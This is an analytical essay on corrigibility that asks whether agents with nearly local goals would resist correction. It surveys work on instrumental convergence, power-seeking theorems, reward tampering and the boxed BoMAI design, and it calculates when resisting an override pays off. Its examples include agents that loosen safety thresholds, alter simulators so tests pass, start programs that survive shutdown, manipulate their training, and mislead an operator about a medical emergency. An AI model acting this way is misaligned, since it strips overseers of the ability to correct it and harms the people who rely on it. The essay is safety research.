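Many arguments about instrumental incentives establish only the direction of those incentives, not how strong they are. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow distinguishes what would be valuable for an agent to have from what would be rational for it to pursue. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take to get it. Similarly, control over its off switch may be valuable to an agent but not worth what the agent would have to give up to get it.

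In one of Gallow's examples, an imaginary superintelligence called Sia has a nearly local goal. She wants only to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Stopping to hoard resources or improve her own mind would delay the milk, so it would be irrational. The example leaves open how Sia would respond to someone who tried to stop her on the way. Avoiding that person might take a few seconds, but getting caught might prevent the delivery entirely.

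Some people reply that pursuing resources and technology will have such small downsides for a superintelligence that it will do so anyway. Gallow objects that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about the agent's desires. The objection is fair when we know nothing about those desires. But we do know that an agent with a nearly local goal cares very little about the outside world, so it will hardly mind most of the damage that resistance does there. The remaining downsides are inside the domain, such as the delay to the milk.

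Gallow then asks what a rational agent would do if its desires were chosen at random. Given any two acts, it is as likely to prefer one as the other. With three or more, it is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. In one of his examples, the chances of choosing each of three acts are about 38%, 33% and 29%, so a real bias can be a matter of a few percentage points. He also finds biases towards preserving one's desires and towards keeping more choices open later, but none towards survival. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the bias towards preserving desires, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require agents to preserve their goals. If that is right, agents may have less reason to resist retraining than the standard argument suggests.

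However, results about random desires don't transfer easily to a goal designed to be local. In Gallow's model, learning how much Sia values one possible world reveals nothing about how much she values any other. With a perfectly local goal, any two worlds in which the same things happen inside the domain have the same value. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), which builds on Gallow's work, suggests that arguments for power-seeking may need more substantive assumptions about the agents. Locality is such an assumption, and it mostly counts against power-seeking if the designers have achieved it.

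### Which kinds of power would a local agent want?

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic than Gallow to the idea that power is useful for most goals. He defines an agent's power by the range of probability distributions over outcomes that it can bring about. Suppose one position offers everything that another does, and a little more in every direction. Tarsney proves that any expected utility maximiser that is not indifferent between all outcomes will prefer the first position. It will also accept a small enough risk to reach it.

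The theorem also applies to agents with local goals, because they care about what happens in the domain. But "every direction" includes more control over the domain itself, so the theorem doesn't imply that these agents would want a power that affects only outside events.

The theorem doesn't determine how much risk an agent would accept. Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict the choices of agents whose goals we know nothing about. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6. An agent that is happy with every outcome but one prefers the first position, where it is certain to get a satisfactory outcome, to the second, where its best chance is 5/6.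 An agent that wants just one of the outcomes prefers the second position, where its chance of getting that outcome is 1/2 instead of 1/3.

Like the agent that is easy to please, a local agent whose work is going well is satisfied with nearly every future except those in which someone interrupts it. It would have little use for vast power, but it would value the ability to prevent interruptions. A local goal might therefore greatly reduce an agent's interest in power generally while leaving most of its interest in avoiding correction, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to use local goals to make agents corrigible.

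Apart from the result about expanding in every direction, Tarsney makes no claim about how much more likely agents are to choose more power. He says it would be most interesting to know how often they would seek it with a limited chance of success (*p*) and a severe penalty for failure (*c*). But he adds that even a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. The incentive may therefore still be a good reason for caution, even though its size is unknown and we can't predict from it what agents will do.

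Tarsney expects nearly absolute power to tempt most agents, unless their prospects without it are already very good or they would have to give up a great deal to seek it. An agent with a small enough leak of both kinds could already have very good prospects without that power.

### What happens when resistance fails?

*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) contains the closest published counterpart to the dependence leak. It considers an agent whose goal takes time to achieve and people who can override the agent at any moment. The possibility of an override reduces what the agent can expect to achieve by *d* = *vL*, where *v* is the probability that the people intervene and *L* is the expected loss if they do. This is the same quantity as *q* × *L*. Clark argues that this reduction gives the agent an incentive to make intervention less likely, but concedes that knowing the direction of the incentive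 without its size is not enough to predict what the agent will do.

Today's language models can work out the direction of the incentive. Clark gave eight of them only the premises, including a fixed goal and a standing human override, and asked what followed. In the main experiment, 60 of 79 answers concluded that the agent has an instrumental reason to reduce the probability or impact of intervention. Clark notes that this doesn't establish what goals any deployed system has. The models also didn't have to decide whether resisting would be worthwhile in a particular situation.

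Clark sets out what that decision would require. An attempt to avoid an override has some chance of succeeding, but it also has some chance, *r*, of provoking an intervention that would not otherwise have happened. Let *k* be the cost of making the attempt and *D* the loss from a provoked intervention, which Clark assumes is at least as large as *L*. If success removes practically the whole threat, the agent's net gain is

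(*p* × *q* × *L*) − *k* − *r* × (*D* − *q* × *L*).

The last two terms are the costs that *c* lumps together. They show that *c* rises as *q* falls, because an agent that people would probably have left alone has more to lose by alarming them.

Suppose *p* is 0.5, *k* is 0.02, *r* is 0.1, and both *L* and *D* are 1. If *q* is 0.3, the net gain from resisting is 0.15 − 0.02 − 0.07, or 0.06, so the agent resists. If *q* is 0.1, the net gain is 0.05 − 0.02 − 0.09, or −0.06, so it accepts correction. The break-even point is *q* = 0.2, compared with 0.04 when *c* was fixed at 0.02. The net gain from resisting can therefore fall faster than the leak does when failed resistance is likely to get the agent shut down. Clark similarly concludes, in general terms, that the incentive is weakest where intervention is already unlikely, and that below a certain point no attempt is worthwhile.

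This protection disappears once the operators have decided to intervene. If *q* is close to 1, the agent has almost nothing to lose by provoking a shutdown, because it expects one anyway. Its net gain is then about 0.5 − 0.02, or 0.48. The operators could restore some deterrence by making a provoked intervention worse than an ordinary one, but only if it is worse for the agent's goals within its own domain.

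Clark compares four ways an agent can respond to the threat of an override: accepting it, becoming indispensable, influencing the people who hold the override, and removing them. Removing everyone would also deprive the agent of the electricity, repairs and other support that people provide. If these are worth more to it than *q* × *L*, removal would leave it worse off than accepting the override, even if removal took no effort or resources and was certain to succeed. The same dependence on people that gives the agent a reason to resist them therefore also gives it a reason not to remove them.

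The quieter responses have less of this drawback. Clark notes that employees and firms almost never remove the people they answer to, but they do lobby, withhold information and make themselves hard to replace. Corrigibility rules out manipulation as well as force, so a local goal that only makes the most drastic resistance unattractive isn't enough. The relevant *c* is the one for whichever response suits the agent best, which may be much lower than the *c* for using force.

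Clark's argument applies only to agents that see no benefit in correction. An agent that expects its overseers to prevent mistakes might lose little from their interventions, or even gain. For example, a chess robot with a faulty memory might win more games if an engineer stopped it for repairs. *L* should therefore be the loss from interruption minus any such benefit. The benefit could reduce a dependence leak without changing the goal or the hardware, but Clark warns that it shrinks as the agent becomes more competent.

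## Can a capable enough agent have reason to resist however weak the link?

A small leak is harmless only if the agent would lose more by resisting correction than it could gain through the leak. In the running example, an agent with a value leak of ε = 0.001 accepted correction because by resisting it would have lost 0.02, for an expected gain of only 0.005. Some researchers doubt that the loss would stay that large for a very capable agent. If such an agent could resist without giving up anything it values, even the smallest leak might lead it to resist.

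### Why a tiny leak can decide the choice

In the example, the agent's best action switches abruptly from accepting correction to resisting when ε passes 0.004, but the net benefit of resisting changes smoothly. At ε = 0.0041, the agent expects to gain 0.0205 and lose 0.02 by resisting, a net gain of only 0.0005, even though its choice matters a great deal to the people who wanted to correct it.

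Now suppose that the agent would do equally well inside its domain whether it resisted or accepted correction. It would then prefer to resist if ε were above zero and to accept if ε were below zero, which would mean that it slightly dislikes what resistance brings about outside the domain. Making ε a thousand times smaller would not change the choice, because only its sign matters.

An agent with spare time could face exact ties often, even if they seem rare. Suppose it finishes its work in the simulation an hour before the operators plan to turn it off. Nothing it does in that hour affects the simulation, so a leak of one part in a billion could determine how it spends the whole hour.

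If there is no link, the goal favors neither resisting correction nor accepting it. For instance, Thorstad (2024) notes in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that the agent in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model doesn't mind draining resources from a region it is indifferent to.

The agent's behaviour outside its domain also depends on how it breaks ties. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) compares two robots that know nothing about their designer's wishes. The first is a humanoid controlled by an untrained neural network. It also knows nothing about its surroundings, and will probably fall over and lie there. The second is superintelligent and maximises an arbitrary reward function, using everything it knows about the world to bring about whatever that function rewards. The result is likely to be catastrophic, because most of the outcomes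 it might aim for are very different from the world people want.

Their model doesn't include leaks, but the comparison still seems to apply. An agent that breaks ties at random resembles the untrained robot, while an agent with an accidental leak resembles the superintelligent one, because it chooses among plans that tie inside the domain by how well they satisfy the leak.

One reply is that an agent rarely has effort to spare. If it could use the last hour to improve the simulation a little, using that hour to resist would mean achieving less inside the domain, and a weak enough link to the outside world would not make up for the loss. This is a good reason to prefer goals that always leave more useful work to do. But an agent with endless work also has a reason to want more computers and to object when someone stops it. A goal the agent can finish avoids this problem but leaves it with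 idle time, which it could use to resist.

### How capability lowers the cost of resisting

Resistance takes effort, may delay the agent's work and may fail. A more capable agent can reduce all of these costs. Suppose the agent in the example improves until it is certain to succeed (*p* = 1) and resisting costs it only 0.0001. The outside gain, *G*, is still 10. The value of ε at which it starts to resist falls from 0.004 to

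0.0001 ÷ (1 × 10) = 0.00001.

An agent with ε = 0.001 now expects to gain 0.01 by resisting, 100 times the cost, though its goal and its leak are the same as when it accepted correction. The same happens with a dependence leak. An agent that would lose everything inside its domain if interrupted used to accept a 1% chance of interruption. It now resists if the chance is above 0.01%.

One reason the sacrifice needed to resist would fall so far is that a capable agent can consider more plans and choose the one that requires the least. Suppose the sacrifices required by different ways to resist are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. An agent that can think of four ways should expect the smallest sacrifice to be about 0.02, and one that can think of 999 should expect it to be about 0.0001. Cohen, in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, makes a similar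 point about sacrifices in general. Claiming that something requires a certain sacrifice means claiming that no other way to get it requires less, which is hard to establish for an agent that is better than we are at finding such ways.

The same search makes it difficult to protect an off switch by blocking bad plans one at a time. If engineers block the ten plans, out of 999, that would lose the agent the least, the agent should expect to lose about 0.0011 with the next best plan, still far less than the 0.01 it would gain. AI safety researchers call this the "nearest unblocked neighbour" problem, because the agent moves to the most similar plan that nobody has blocked.

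Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that runs an energy grid. Its reward depends on having few outages and on passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then alters the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. Its designers could forbid either trick once they knew about it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent can safely maximise a reward function only if the function contains a prohibitive amount of information about what the designers want. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still gives useful results.

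An off switch can have the same problem. Cohen considers an agent that always plans as if nobody will press the switch. The agent has no reason to guard the switch, but it might still start a second program to gain power on its behalf, because that program would keep running if the connection broke or someone unplugged the original machine. Pressing the switch would then turn off the original agent but not the second program.

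Measures that make every plan less valuable to the agent work better than blocking particular plans. If better security reduced the value of each of the 999 plans by 0.02, the agent with ε = 0.001 would go back to accepting correction, because its expected gain is only 0.01.

What the agent loses by resisting also need not shrink to zero. Suppose any form of resistance takes at least a millionth of the agent's computing time, and what the agent achieves inside the domain is proportional to that time. Resisting then lowers its achievement there by at least 0.000001, so a leak below 0.0000001 is safe in the example even if the agent is certain to succeed. This protection is weak because no test is likely to confirm that a leak is that small, and if successful resistance gives the agent access to more computers, it may gain more computing time than it used.

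Both sides of the dispute are partly right. With any leak above zero, the agent will resist correction if it loses little enough by resisting. But as long as it would lose something, a small enough leak will lead it to accept correction. If developers leave the goal unchanged while making the agent more capable, their margin of safety shrinks because the agent loses less by resisting. Approximate locality continues to protect them if they can keep reducing the leak at least as fast as that loss falls.

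### When the outside prize has no upper limit

A small weight on events outside the domain can become dangerous even if the agent would lose just as much by resisting, because the possible gain from those events can grow. If there is no limit to how much the agent could value them, then for any fixed weight ε, some outside gain is large enough to outweigh everything inside the domain.

For example, suppose an agent values its current simulation at 1 and every later simulation at a millionth of that. If it could run a trillion later simulations, they would be worth a million to it. Even a one-in-ten-thousand chance of running them would be worth 100, so it might risk its entire current simulation on a plan that would almost certainly fail. The agent need not be especially capable to reason this way, as long as it can recognize the opportunity and calculate its expected value.

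*Instrumental Convergence*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, claims that a superintelligence with open-ended preferences would want to share the universe with as few other superintelligences as possible, because it would then have more resources to spend on those preferences. An agent that cares almost only about its simulation would want the same thing if its leak were open-ended.

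A limit on the agent's total utility would rule this out. If the total can never exceed 1, and the agent already expects 0.99 from its simulation, all the later simulations together can add at most 0.01. The limit has to apply to everything the agent cares about, because a limit on only the intended goal would miss a leak that training introduced by accident.

It is also unclear how likely such open-ended values are. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad uses "rapid swamping" for agents that value some goal so strongly that an achievable amount of it could outweigh the harm of disempowering humanity. He accepts that training will produce goals that are wrong in some ways, but thinks people who expect errors on this scale need a further argument. That seems fair. An open-ended leak is one way a small error could have effects on this scale, but it doesn't follow that leaks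 are usually open-ended.

### Bounded goals and endless precautions

Even a bounded goal can motivate an agent to acquire resources without limit, because the agent can always try to make success more certain. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) study an agent that must learn its goal from a signal such as a reward. They argue that no observation can show the agent whether it should care about what the signal is meant to report or about the signal itself. The agent may therefore conclude that its goal is to receive the signal, and try to control the signal.

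An article in The Conversation illustrates this with an imaginary box that displays a number between 0 and 1 to report how good the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as a reward. The agent's past rewards have always matched both the number on the box and the number the camera sees, so it can test which one determines its reward by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward matches the paper, and the agent then tries to maximise the number the camera sees.

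The agent's goal now covers a very small domain, and its reward can never exceed 1. But an asteroid, a cosmic ray or a person could damage the camera, and the agent can always use more energy to reduce that risk. Cohen and colleagues conclude that it would compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth to build a fortress around the camera. This is an extreme case of a dependence leak, since the agent places no value on anything outside the camera's view.

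A bounded gain can lead to unlimited use of energy. Suppose there is a 1% risk that something will damage the camera, and each doubling of the energy used for defence halves that risk. The first doubling adds 0.005 to the agent's expected reward, the second adds 0.0025, and so on. Every doubling adds something, but together they can never add more than 0.01. If each doubling also reduces the agent's reward by 0.0001, the agent stops after six and uses 64 times as much energy as it started with. If the reduction is a billionth, it stops after 23 and uses more than eight million times as much. If there is no reduction, it never stops.

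The argument depends on several assumptions about the agent. Cohen lists six:

- It can form hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a human can.
- It understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on them.
- It has no strong built-in bias against the hypothesis that its goal is the physical signal.
- It can test that hypothesis cheaply.
- If no theoretical argument rules out some achievement, an agent with enough different actions available can probably manage it.
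- It can probably beat a less capable agent in any contest that it is possible to win.

The assumption about bias matters most for local goals. Cohen accepts that it may well fail for an agent that has only ever seen chess boards. Such an agent could explain its rewards very simply by supposing that the world is a chess board and that winning produces reward. A far more complicated explanation is that the world is the Earth, that a computer on it simulates chess, and that reward comes from one of the computer's memory cells. An agent that believed the simpler explanation would have no reason to interfere with the computer.

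Cohen doesn't expect this to protect people for long. Human experts now add a lot of value by finding small, self-contained problems whose solutions are useful in the real world, as the designers of the protein-structure program AlphaFold did. A very advanced agent could find such problems itself, so its operators would have little incentive to confine it to one. This is a prediction about what developers will find profitable, and it gives no reason to think that a local goal would fail if developers accepted the loss of usefulness.

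The assumption that an agent gives up little by running an experiment may also be wrong. If an agent cares only about a short episode, an experiment would take up a larger share of the time it cares about, which is why Cohen and colleagues discuss myopia as a possible remedy.

Another weak point in the fortress argument is that precautions carry their own risks. A wall might fall on the camera, or people might fight back. If each doubling of the energy spent on defence had a 0.0001 chance of causing the damage it was meant to prevent, the agent would again stop after six doublings. A capable agent could reduce this risk too, but it would have to do so for enormous projects that nobody had attempted before.

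In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) use this idea to design an agent. Its true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it starts out believing that it might also receive a very low reward, −*L*. After a long run of high rewards, it believes that trying anything new could gain it little but lose it a lot.

Suppose the agent expects 0.99 if it carries on as usual, and is considering a scheme that would raise this to 1 but has probability *x* of leading to −*L* instead. If *L* is 99, the scheme is worth 1 − 100*x*, so the agent tries it only if *x* is below 0.0001. It has to be more than 99.99% sure that nothing will go badly wrong, and it usually won't be in an unprecedented situation, such as building a fortress around a camera. The agent with endless precautions and the agent in golden handcuffs both have bounded goals and expect close to the maximum, but they behave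 differently because the second believes that acting might be disastrous.

The agent hands control to one of its trusted mentors, who may be people or other programs, whenever its expected future reward falls below a fixed level. It also hands over control at random times, less and less often, to learn from them. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually matches or outperforms its best mentor almost all the time, and that when acting on its own, it never causes certain simple kinds of event before a mentor has.

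These proofs concern an idealised agent that no computer could run exactly, and they don't directly show that it would accept correction. Whether it would depends partly on how it values a future in which rewards stop. Ebtekar and Cohen count missing rewards as 0, but expect their results to hold for any value between −*L* and 1. If shutdown stopped the rewards and the agent counted each missing one as −*L*, it would have an extremely strong reason to avoid an ordinary shutdown. The designers would then be relying on the mentor to take over before the agent acted on that reason.

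### Agents that do not maximise

All these arguments assume that the agent picks the best available plan, even if it is better by only a trillionth. Real agents might be less exacting. Suppose an agent treats two plans as equally good whenever their values differ by less than 0.02. With *p* = 1, *G* = 10 and ε = 0.001, resisting can gain it at most 0.01, so the leak no longer gives it a reason to resist, even if resisting has no downside.

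However, such an agent has no reason to accept correction either. It is now indifferent where it would have slightly preferred to resist, so something else has to determine whether it resists. The same is true of an agent that takes the first good enough plan it finds, since plans that involve resistance may also be good enough.

Quantilisation, which Cohen and colleagues discuss as another possible remedy, puts a firmer limit on resistance. A quantiliser starts from a safe source of actions, such as what a human would do, and picks at random from the best of them. If it picks from the best 1%, it is at most 100 times as likely as a human to take any particular action. If a human in its position would disable the off switch one time in a million, the quantiliser would do so at most one time in ten thousand. This limit holds regardless of how large the leak is or how little the agent would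 lose by resisting.

The quantiliser, however, can't do much that people would almost never do. Cohen worries that this severely limits its capability, and expects that methods that keep an agent close to human behaviour will become much less useful once agents are generally better than humans. Avoiding maximisation is therefore a plausible way to keep a small leak harmless, but developers might abandon it for the most capable agents, where it would matter most.

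### Decisive strategic advantage

The case for resistance is simplest for an agent with a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let it take control of the world. Carlsmith considers an AI that could do this very easily and in many different ways. It is very likely to succeed, so it has little reason to worry about failure. If it dislikes lying or violence, it can probably find a way to take over that involves neither. It then has reason to take over as long as it likes what it could do with the power even slightly more than its best alternative.

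Carlsmith is writing about AI goals in general, but a small leak could easily meet that condition. Even if an agent with a simulation expects only a one-in-a-million chance of interruption, controlling the world could reduce that chance. In the earlier inequality, *p* is close to 1 and *c* is close to 0, so almost any gain is enough.

*Instrumental Convergence* takes this reasoning further and predicts that a superintelligence will prefer plans that are faster, more reliable, and leave few important decisions to other agents. It also predicts that, until the superintelligence is safe from interference, it will avoid giving any sign that might lead people to shut it down, and may hide a copy of itself in a solar-powered trailer in a desert. Several of these preferences hold "all else equal", so they determine what the agent does only if other things are equal or close enough that the difference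 doesn't matter. A decisive strategic advantage would meet this condition, but a smaller lead might not.

Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible that the first superintelligent agent would have such an advantage if AI progress were very fast. But he doesn't think this is obvious, because other AIs, only somewhat weaker, would already exist. Some would help the same developer improve its cybersecurity and test its systems for monitoring other AIs, while others would belong to competitors. The agent might well fail against all of them, and failure would matter again. But Carlsmith warns that this protection depends on AIs that might also go rogue, together or separately.

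A nearly local goal that wouldn't be safe in the most capable agent could still be safe enough in the agents that guard it. Carlsmith suggests AIs with short-term goals could help restrain more powerful ones, because tasks such as looking for backdoors in code, or judging whether a proposed action is suspicious, don't seem to require long-term planning. Two agents that each care only about their own current task also have no shared long-term aim to cooperate on, although they might still make a deal if each had something to offer the other.

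However, an agent can resist correction even if it is far from able to take over the world. Carlsmith describes a possible AI that, unless someone monitored its thoughts, could manipulate its training to stop anyone from changing its values. It could not escape from its developer's computers or defeat anyone, so taking over the world would be very difficult, but resisting retraining might take almost no effort. Developers may therefore lose the ability to correct an agent well before they need to worry about it taking control of anything else.

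### The power-seeking theorems

The best-known formal results about avoiding shutdown come from Turner and colleagues, whose 2021 paper Thorstad examines in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. In their model, an agent moves between a finite number of states, each with a reward, and a state gives the agent more power if the agent can expect to collect more reward from there on. If one state offers all the options that another does, and more, it gives the agent at least as much power under most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states. Moving towards the larger set of options also tends to be the best action.

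Shutdown is optimal under few reward assignments because it is a single state that leads nowhere else. Suppose an agent can either shut down or stay on, and staying on lets it reach any of nine other states and remain there. If ten different rewards are assigned to these ten states at random, shutdown gets the highest reward in a tenth of cases, and a patient agent stays on in the rest.

A perfectly local goal gives the agent no reason to prefer staying on, which doesn't contradict the theorems. If nothing inside the agent's domain depends on which of the ten states it ends up in, they all have the same reward, and shuffling the rewards changes nothing. If a leak then makes the rewards differ by no more than a billionth, staying on is again best in nine tenths of cases, just as it would be if they differed by a million. The theorems are about how many arrangements of rewards favour staying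 on, not by how much. They therefore fit the case where staying on requires no sacrifice, but don't show whether a small leak would be worth acting on if staying on required one.

Thorstad has several objections to using the theorems as evidence that AI will disempower humanity. One is that they mostly concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, so it takes further argument to show that an agent would seize power over everyone. This objection matters less for corrigibility, because an agent that avoids shutdown already resists correction, even if it seeks nothing more.

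Thorstad also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move among but never leave. In each state the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, the theorems imply that most agents will tend to enter it. Either this is an easy way to make agents harmless, or a sensible agent would see that Dreamland's states are much alike and give them similar values. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for the second answer, but points out that it undermines the original argument, because if it makes little difference to the agent whether Dreamland has one state or a million, we can't infer much from the fact that shutdown has only one.

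Thorstad's third objection is that an agent acts on its actual values, not on the values it would have if someone shuffled them. He thinks it good to help an old lady across the road and very bad to rob her. Swapping these values would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one, and listing many other crimes he might commit doesn't make it more likely. Similarly, if developers train a capable agent reasonably well, we learn little about the values it will have by counting the possible values that favour avoiding shutdown.

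This is a strong objection to treating an agent's whole goal as a random draw, but a weaker one to treating an accidental leak that way. Training shapes the goal by rewarding what the agent does inside the domain. A leak too small to affect that behaviour gets no such feedback, so its direction might be closer to random. It might also not be random. A system that learned from human writing could have picked up a slight respect for the people in charge, and its leak would then favour accepting correction. The theorems don't help decide between these possibilities.

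In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad adds that the theorems often describe agents with little moral understanding or motivation, and that we shouldn't assume a superintelligence would be like that. But an agent with a nearly local goal might understand morality well and still have almost no moral motivation, because its designers made it care about little except its simulation.

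## Do proofs of locality hold when their assumptions are only nearly true?

If designers could prove that a goal had no leaks, it wouldn't matter how capable the agent was or how little it would lose by resisting correction. Researchers have proved something close to this for two designs. One seals the agent in a room and rewards it only for what happens there during one episode. The other lets the agent act in the world but trains it on one step at a time. Both proofs rest on assumptions that no real system is likely to meet exactly.

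### A sealed room and a single episode

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), an agent that runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. Each episode has a fixed number of steps. At each step, BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. BoMAI tries to maximize its reward in the current episode and gives no weight to reward in later ones.

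The room has one door, and no information can leave while it is closed. If the operator presses the button to open it, the episode ends before the door moves, and BoMAI gets a reward of 0 for every remaining step. The next episode begins only when an operator starts it, and the door then locks again.

Suppose BoMAI could persuade the operator to release a computer virus that would give BoMAI control of the world's banks. The operator would have to leave the room to release it, and by then the episode would be over and its rewards fixed, so controlling the banks could not increase them. In a causal influence diagram, no path runs from BoMAI's actions through the outside world to the rewards it is maximising.

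Like any agent that cares only about one episode, BoMAI has no reason to resist retraining between episodes, but it does have a reason to resist ending an episode early. If ten steps remain and BoMAI expects a reward of 0.9 from each, it would lose a total reward of 9 if the operator left. Wei Dai gives an example in the comments on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (Cohen, 2019), a forum post that presented an early draft of the BoMAI paper. The operator describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. The right answer is yes, but BoMAI would say no, because an operator who heard "yes" would leave.

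This is the usual incentive to resist interruption, and it arises even though BoMAI's goal is about as local as anyone has managed to make one. Dai later suggested letting the operator enter a single total reward at any time. Cohen agreed that this reward could end the episode, which would remove BoMAI's reason to keep the operator in the room as long as possible. BoMAI would still have a reason to prevent anyone from stopping it before it received the reward.

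BoMAI needs a second person, a mentor, who chooses its actions for whole episodes so that it can learn from them. Cohen explains in the forum discussion that an agent exploring on its own would have to try everything, including killing everyone, in case that was a "weird cheat code". Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI calls on the mentor less and less often and eventually collects at least as much reward as the mentor would. Nobody could run BoMAI as they define it, because it would have to simulate the entire world and a huge number of alternatives.

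### The number in the memory cell

The path argument concerns how the world really works, but BoMAI acts on what it believes, and it has to learn a model of the world from experience. Cohen and colleagues point out a difficulty with this. The operator's rewards end up in the computer's memory, and someone could alter them after the episode. BoMAI could therefore believe either of two things about its reward:

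- Its reward is the number that the operator types.
- Its reward is the number that the computer has stored.

If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both models fit everything BoMAI has seen equally well. But on the second model, BoMAI might do best by tricking the operator so that, after leaving the room, they start a process that overwrites the stored numbers with the highest possible reward. Power over the outside world would then be useful. The causal diagram has no such path because it treats the reward as what the operator types. Cohen and colleagues conclude that "nice" properties of a diagram don't guarantee that an agent in that situation will behave nicely.

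In an agent that averaged over both models, this doubt would act like a small value leak. BoMAI instead plans with only the most probable model. If these were the only two models, BoMAI would act as if the stored-number model were certainly false when its probability was 49%, and certainly true when it was 51%. Small doubts therefore have no effect, but a small change in the evidence could create a complete leak.

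Cohen and colleagues change BoMAI's starting probabilities to keep the first model ahead. Each model is a simple computer program with two working memories. One is unlimited but usable only between episodes, and the other is usable during an episode but has only ℓ cells. A model's starting probability is proportional to β^ℓ, where the designers choose β between 0 and 1.

A program has to output an episode's rewards before the episode ends. If the rewards depend on what the operator does after leaving, the program has to compute those events in advance, using its ℓ cells. If the operator's typing determines the rewards, the program can wait until the episode is over to compute what happened in the outside world, using the unlimited memory.

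Suppose the stored-number model needs ten more cells. If β is 0.5, its starting probability is about a thousand times lower, and if β is 0.1, it is ten billion times lower. As long as the two models keep predicting the same things, later evidence will not reduce this gap.

### What the safety theorem proves

Cohen and colleagues call a world-model "benign" if the reward it predicts corresponds to a real-world feature that BoMAI can't affect through the outside world during the current episode. The number the operator types is such a feature, unlike the number in the memory cell a week later.

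The main assumption in the BoMAI proof, the Space Requirements Assumption, is that any model that predicts the results of BoMAI's actual behavior very accurately but is not benign needs more memory during an episode than a perfectly accurate model of the world. Under this assumption, Theorem 5 states that the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only benign models approaches 1 as β approaches 0.

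The proof has three steps. First, BoMAI's most probable model eventually predicts the results of BoMAI's behaviour very accurately. Second, by the assumption, any model that is this accurate but not benign needs more memory than the true one. Third, if β is small enough, there will probably be a point after which the most probable model never needs more memory than the true one. From then on, the most probable model must be benign.

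The benign model must need less memory than its rival, but the difference can be very small. Suppose the rival needs only two extra cells, and is so simple in other ways that it would otherwise be 1,000 times as probable as the benign model. With β at 0.1, it is still ten times as probable, but with β at 0.01, it is only a tenth as probable. However small the difference in memory, a small enough β makes the benign model more probable. If the two models need the same amount of memory, changing β has no effect on their relative probabilities, and if the benign one needs more, reducing β makes it less probable relative to its rival.

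The evidence for this assumption is thin. Cohen and colleagues looked at ten standard control tasks with a public leaderboard. They measured a task's size by the number of dimensions in its state, and memory by the width of the widest layer in the smallest successful neural network. A task with two dimensions needed a width of 20, while two tasks with 24 dimensions needed 400 and 1,600. But a task with three dimensions needed only 8. They don't claim that these results settle the question, and even a perfect correlation wouldn't, because the assumption covers every accurate model that isn't benign, and a single exception could be enough to break the proof.

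Theorem 5 also doesn't establish how many episodes BoMAI needs before it becomes safe. A commenter on the early draft argued that a theorem about the long run didn't need special treatment of memory. Each time BoMAI acted on the wrong model, that model would predict something different from the right one and lose probability, so BoMAI could do this only a finite number of times. Cohen replied that he wanted to prove that BoMAI becomes safe without first trying anything dangerous. The commenter thought this aim was reasonable but stronger than what the theorem established.

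The distinction matters for correction because an agent that successfully resists once may never have to face its operators again. For the early episodes, Cohen and colleagues have only an informal argument, which seems plausible but is not part of the proof. They expect BoMAI to learn quickly that it gets no more reward after the door opens, long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. The mentor could demonstrate this repeatedly.

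Choosing β is also difficult. In the early draft, β penalised computing time instead of memory. For that version, Cohen recommended starting with a very small β, at which BoMAI would produce random text, and then increasing it. Dai worried that finding the right value would take trial and error, which might not be safe.

### When the room leaks a little

In Cohen and colleagues' design for the room, the operator sits in a glass box surrounded by a near-vacuum, a concrete box, another near-vacuum and a second concrete box with a metal cage to block radio waves. The operator types by blocking laser beams with a hand. If the pressure rises in either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole structure with the operator inside. They consider the operator's job much safer than a coal miner's or an astronaut's.

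Even this room isn't perfectly sealed, because vibrations can travel through the solid support that the glass box needs. The claim is only that, under certain physical assumptions, builders can stop the operator from sending out more than a chosen number of bits during an episode.

Information that leaks out gives BoMAI an incentive only if something also comes back in and changes its rewards before the episode ends. If there is a faint link of this kind, what the operator types depends very slightly on outside events that BoMAI can influence, so even a perfectly accurate model of the world will generally not be benign. The Space Requirements Assumption would then require this model to use more memory than itself, which is impossible. Theorem 5 therefore no longer applies, however weak the link is.

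BoMAI might still be safe without the theorem. Let δ be the most by which BoMAI could change the probability of any outcome of the episode by acting through the outside world. If the episode's total reward is between 0 and *m*, outside influence can raise the expected total by at most

δ × *m*.

For an episode of 100 steps with δ at 0.0001, the most BoMAI could gain is 0.01, so it wouldn't give up a single step's reward of 0.9 to get it. By this measure, a weak enough link creates only a small incentive, even though the link invalidates the proof.

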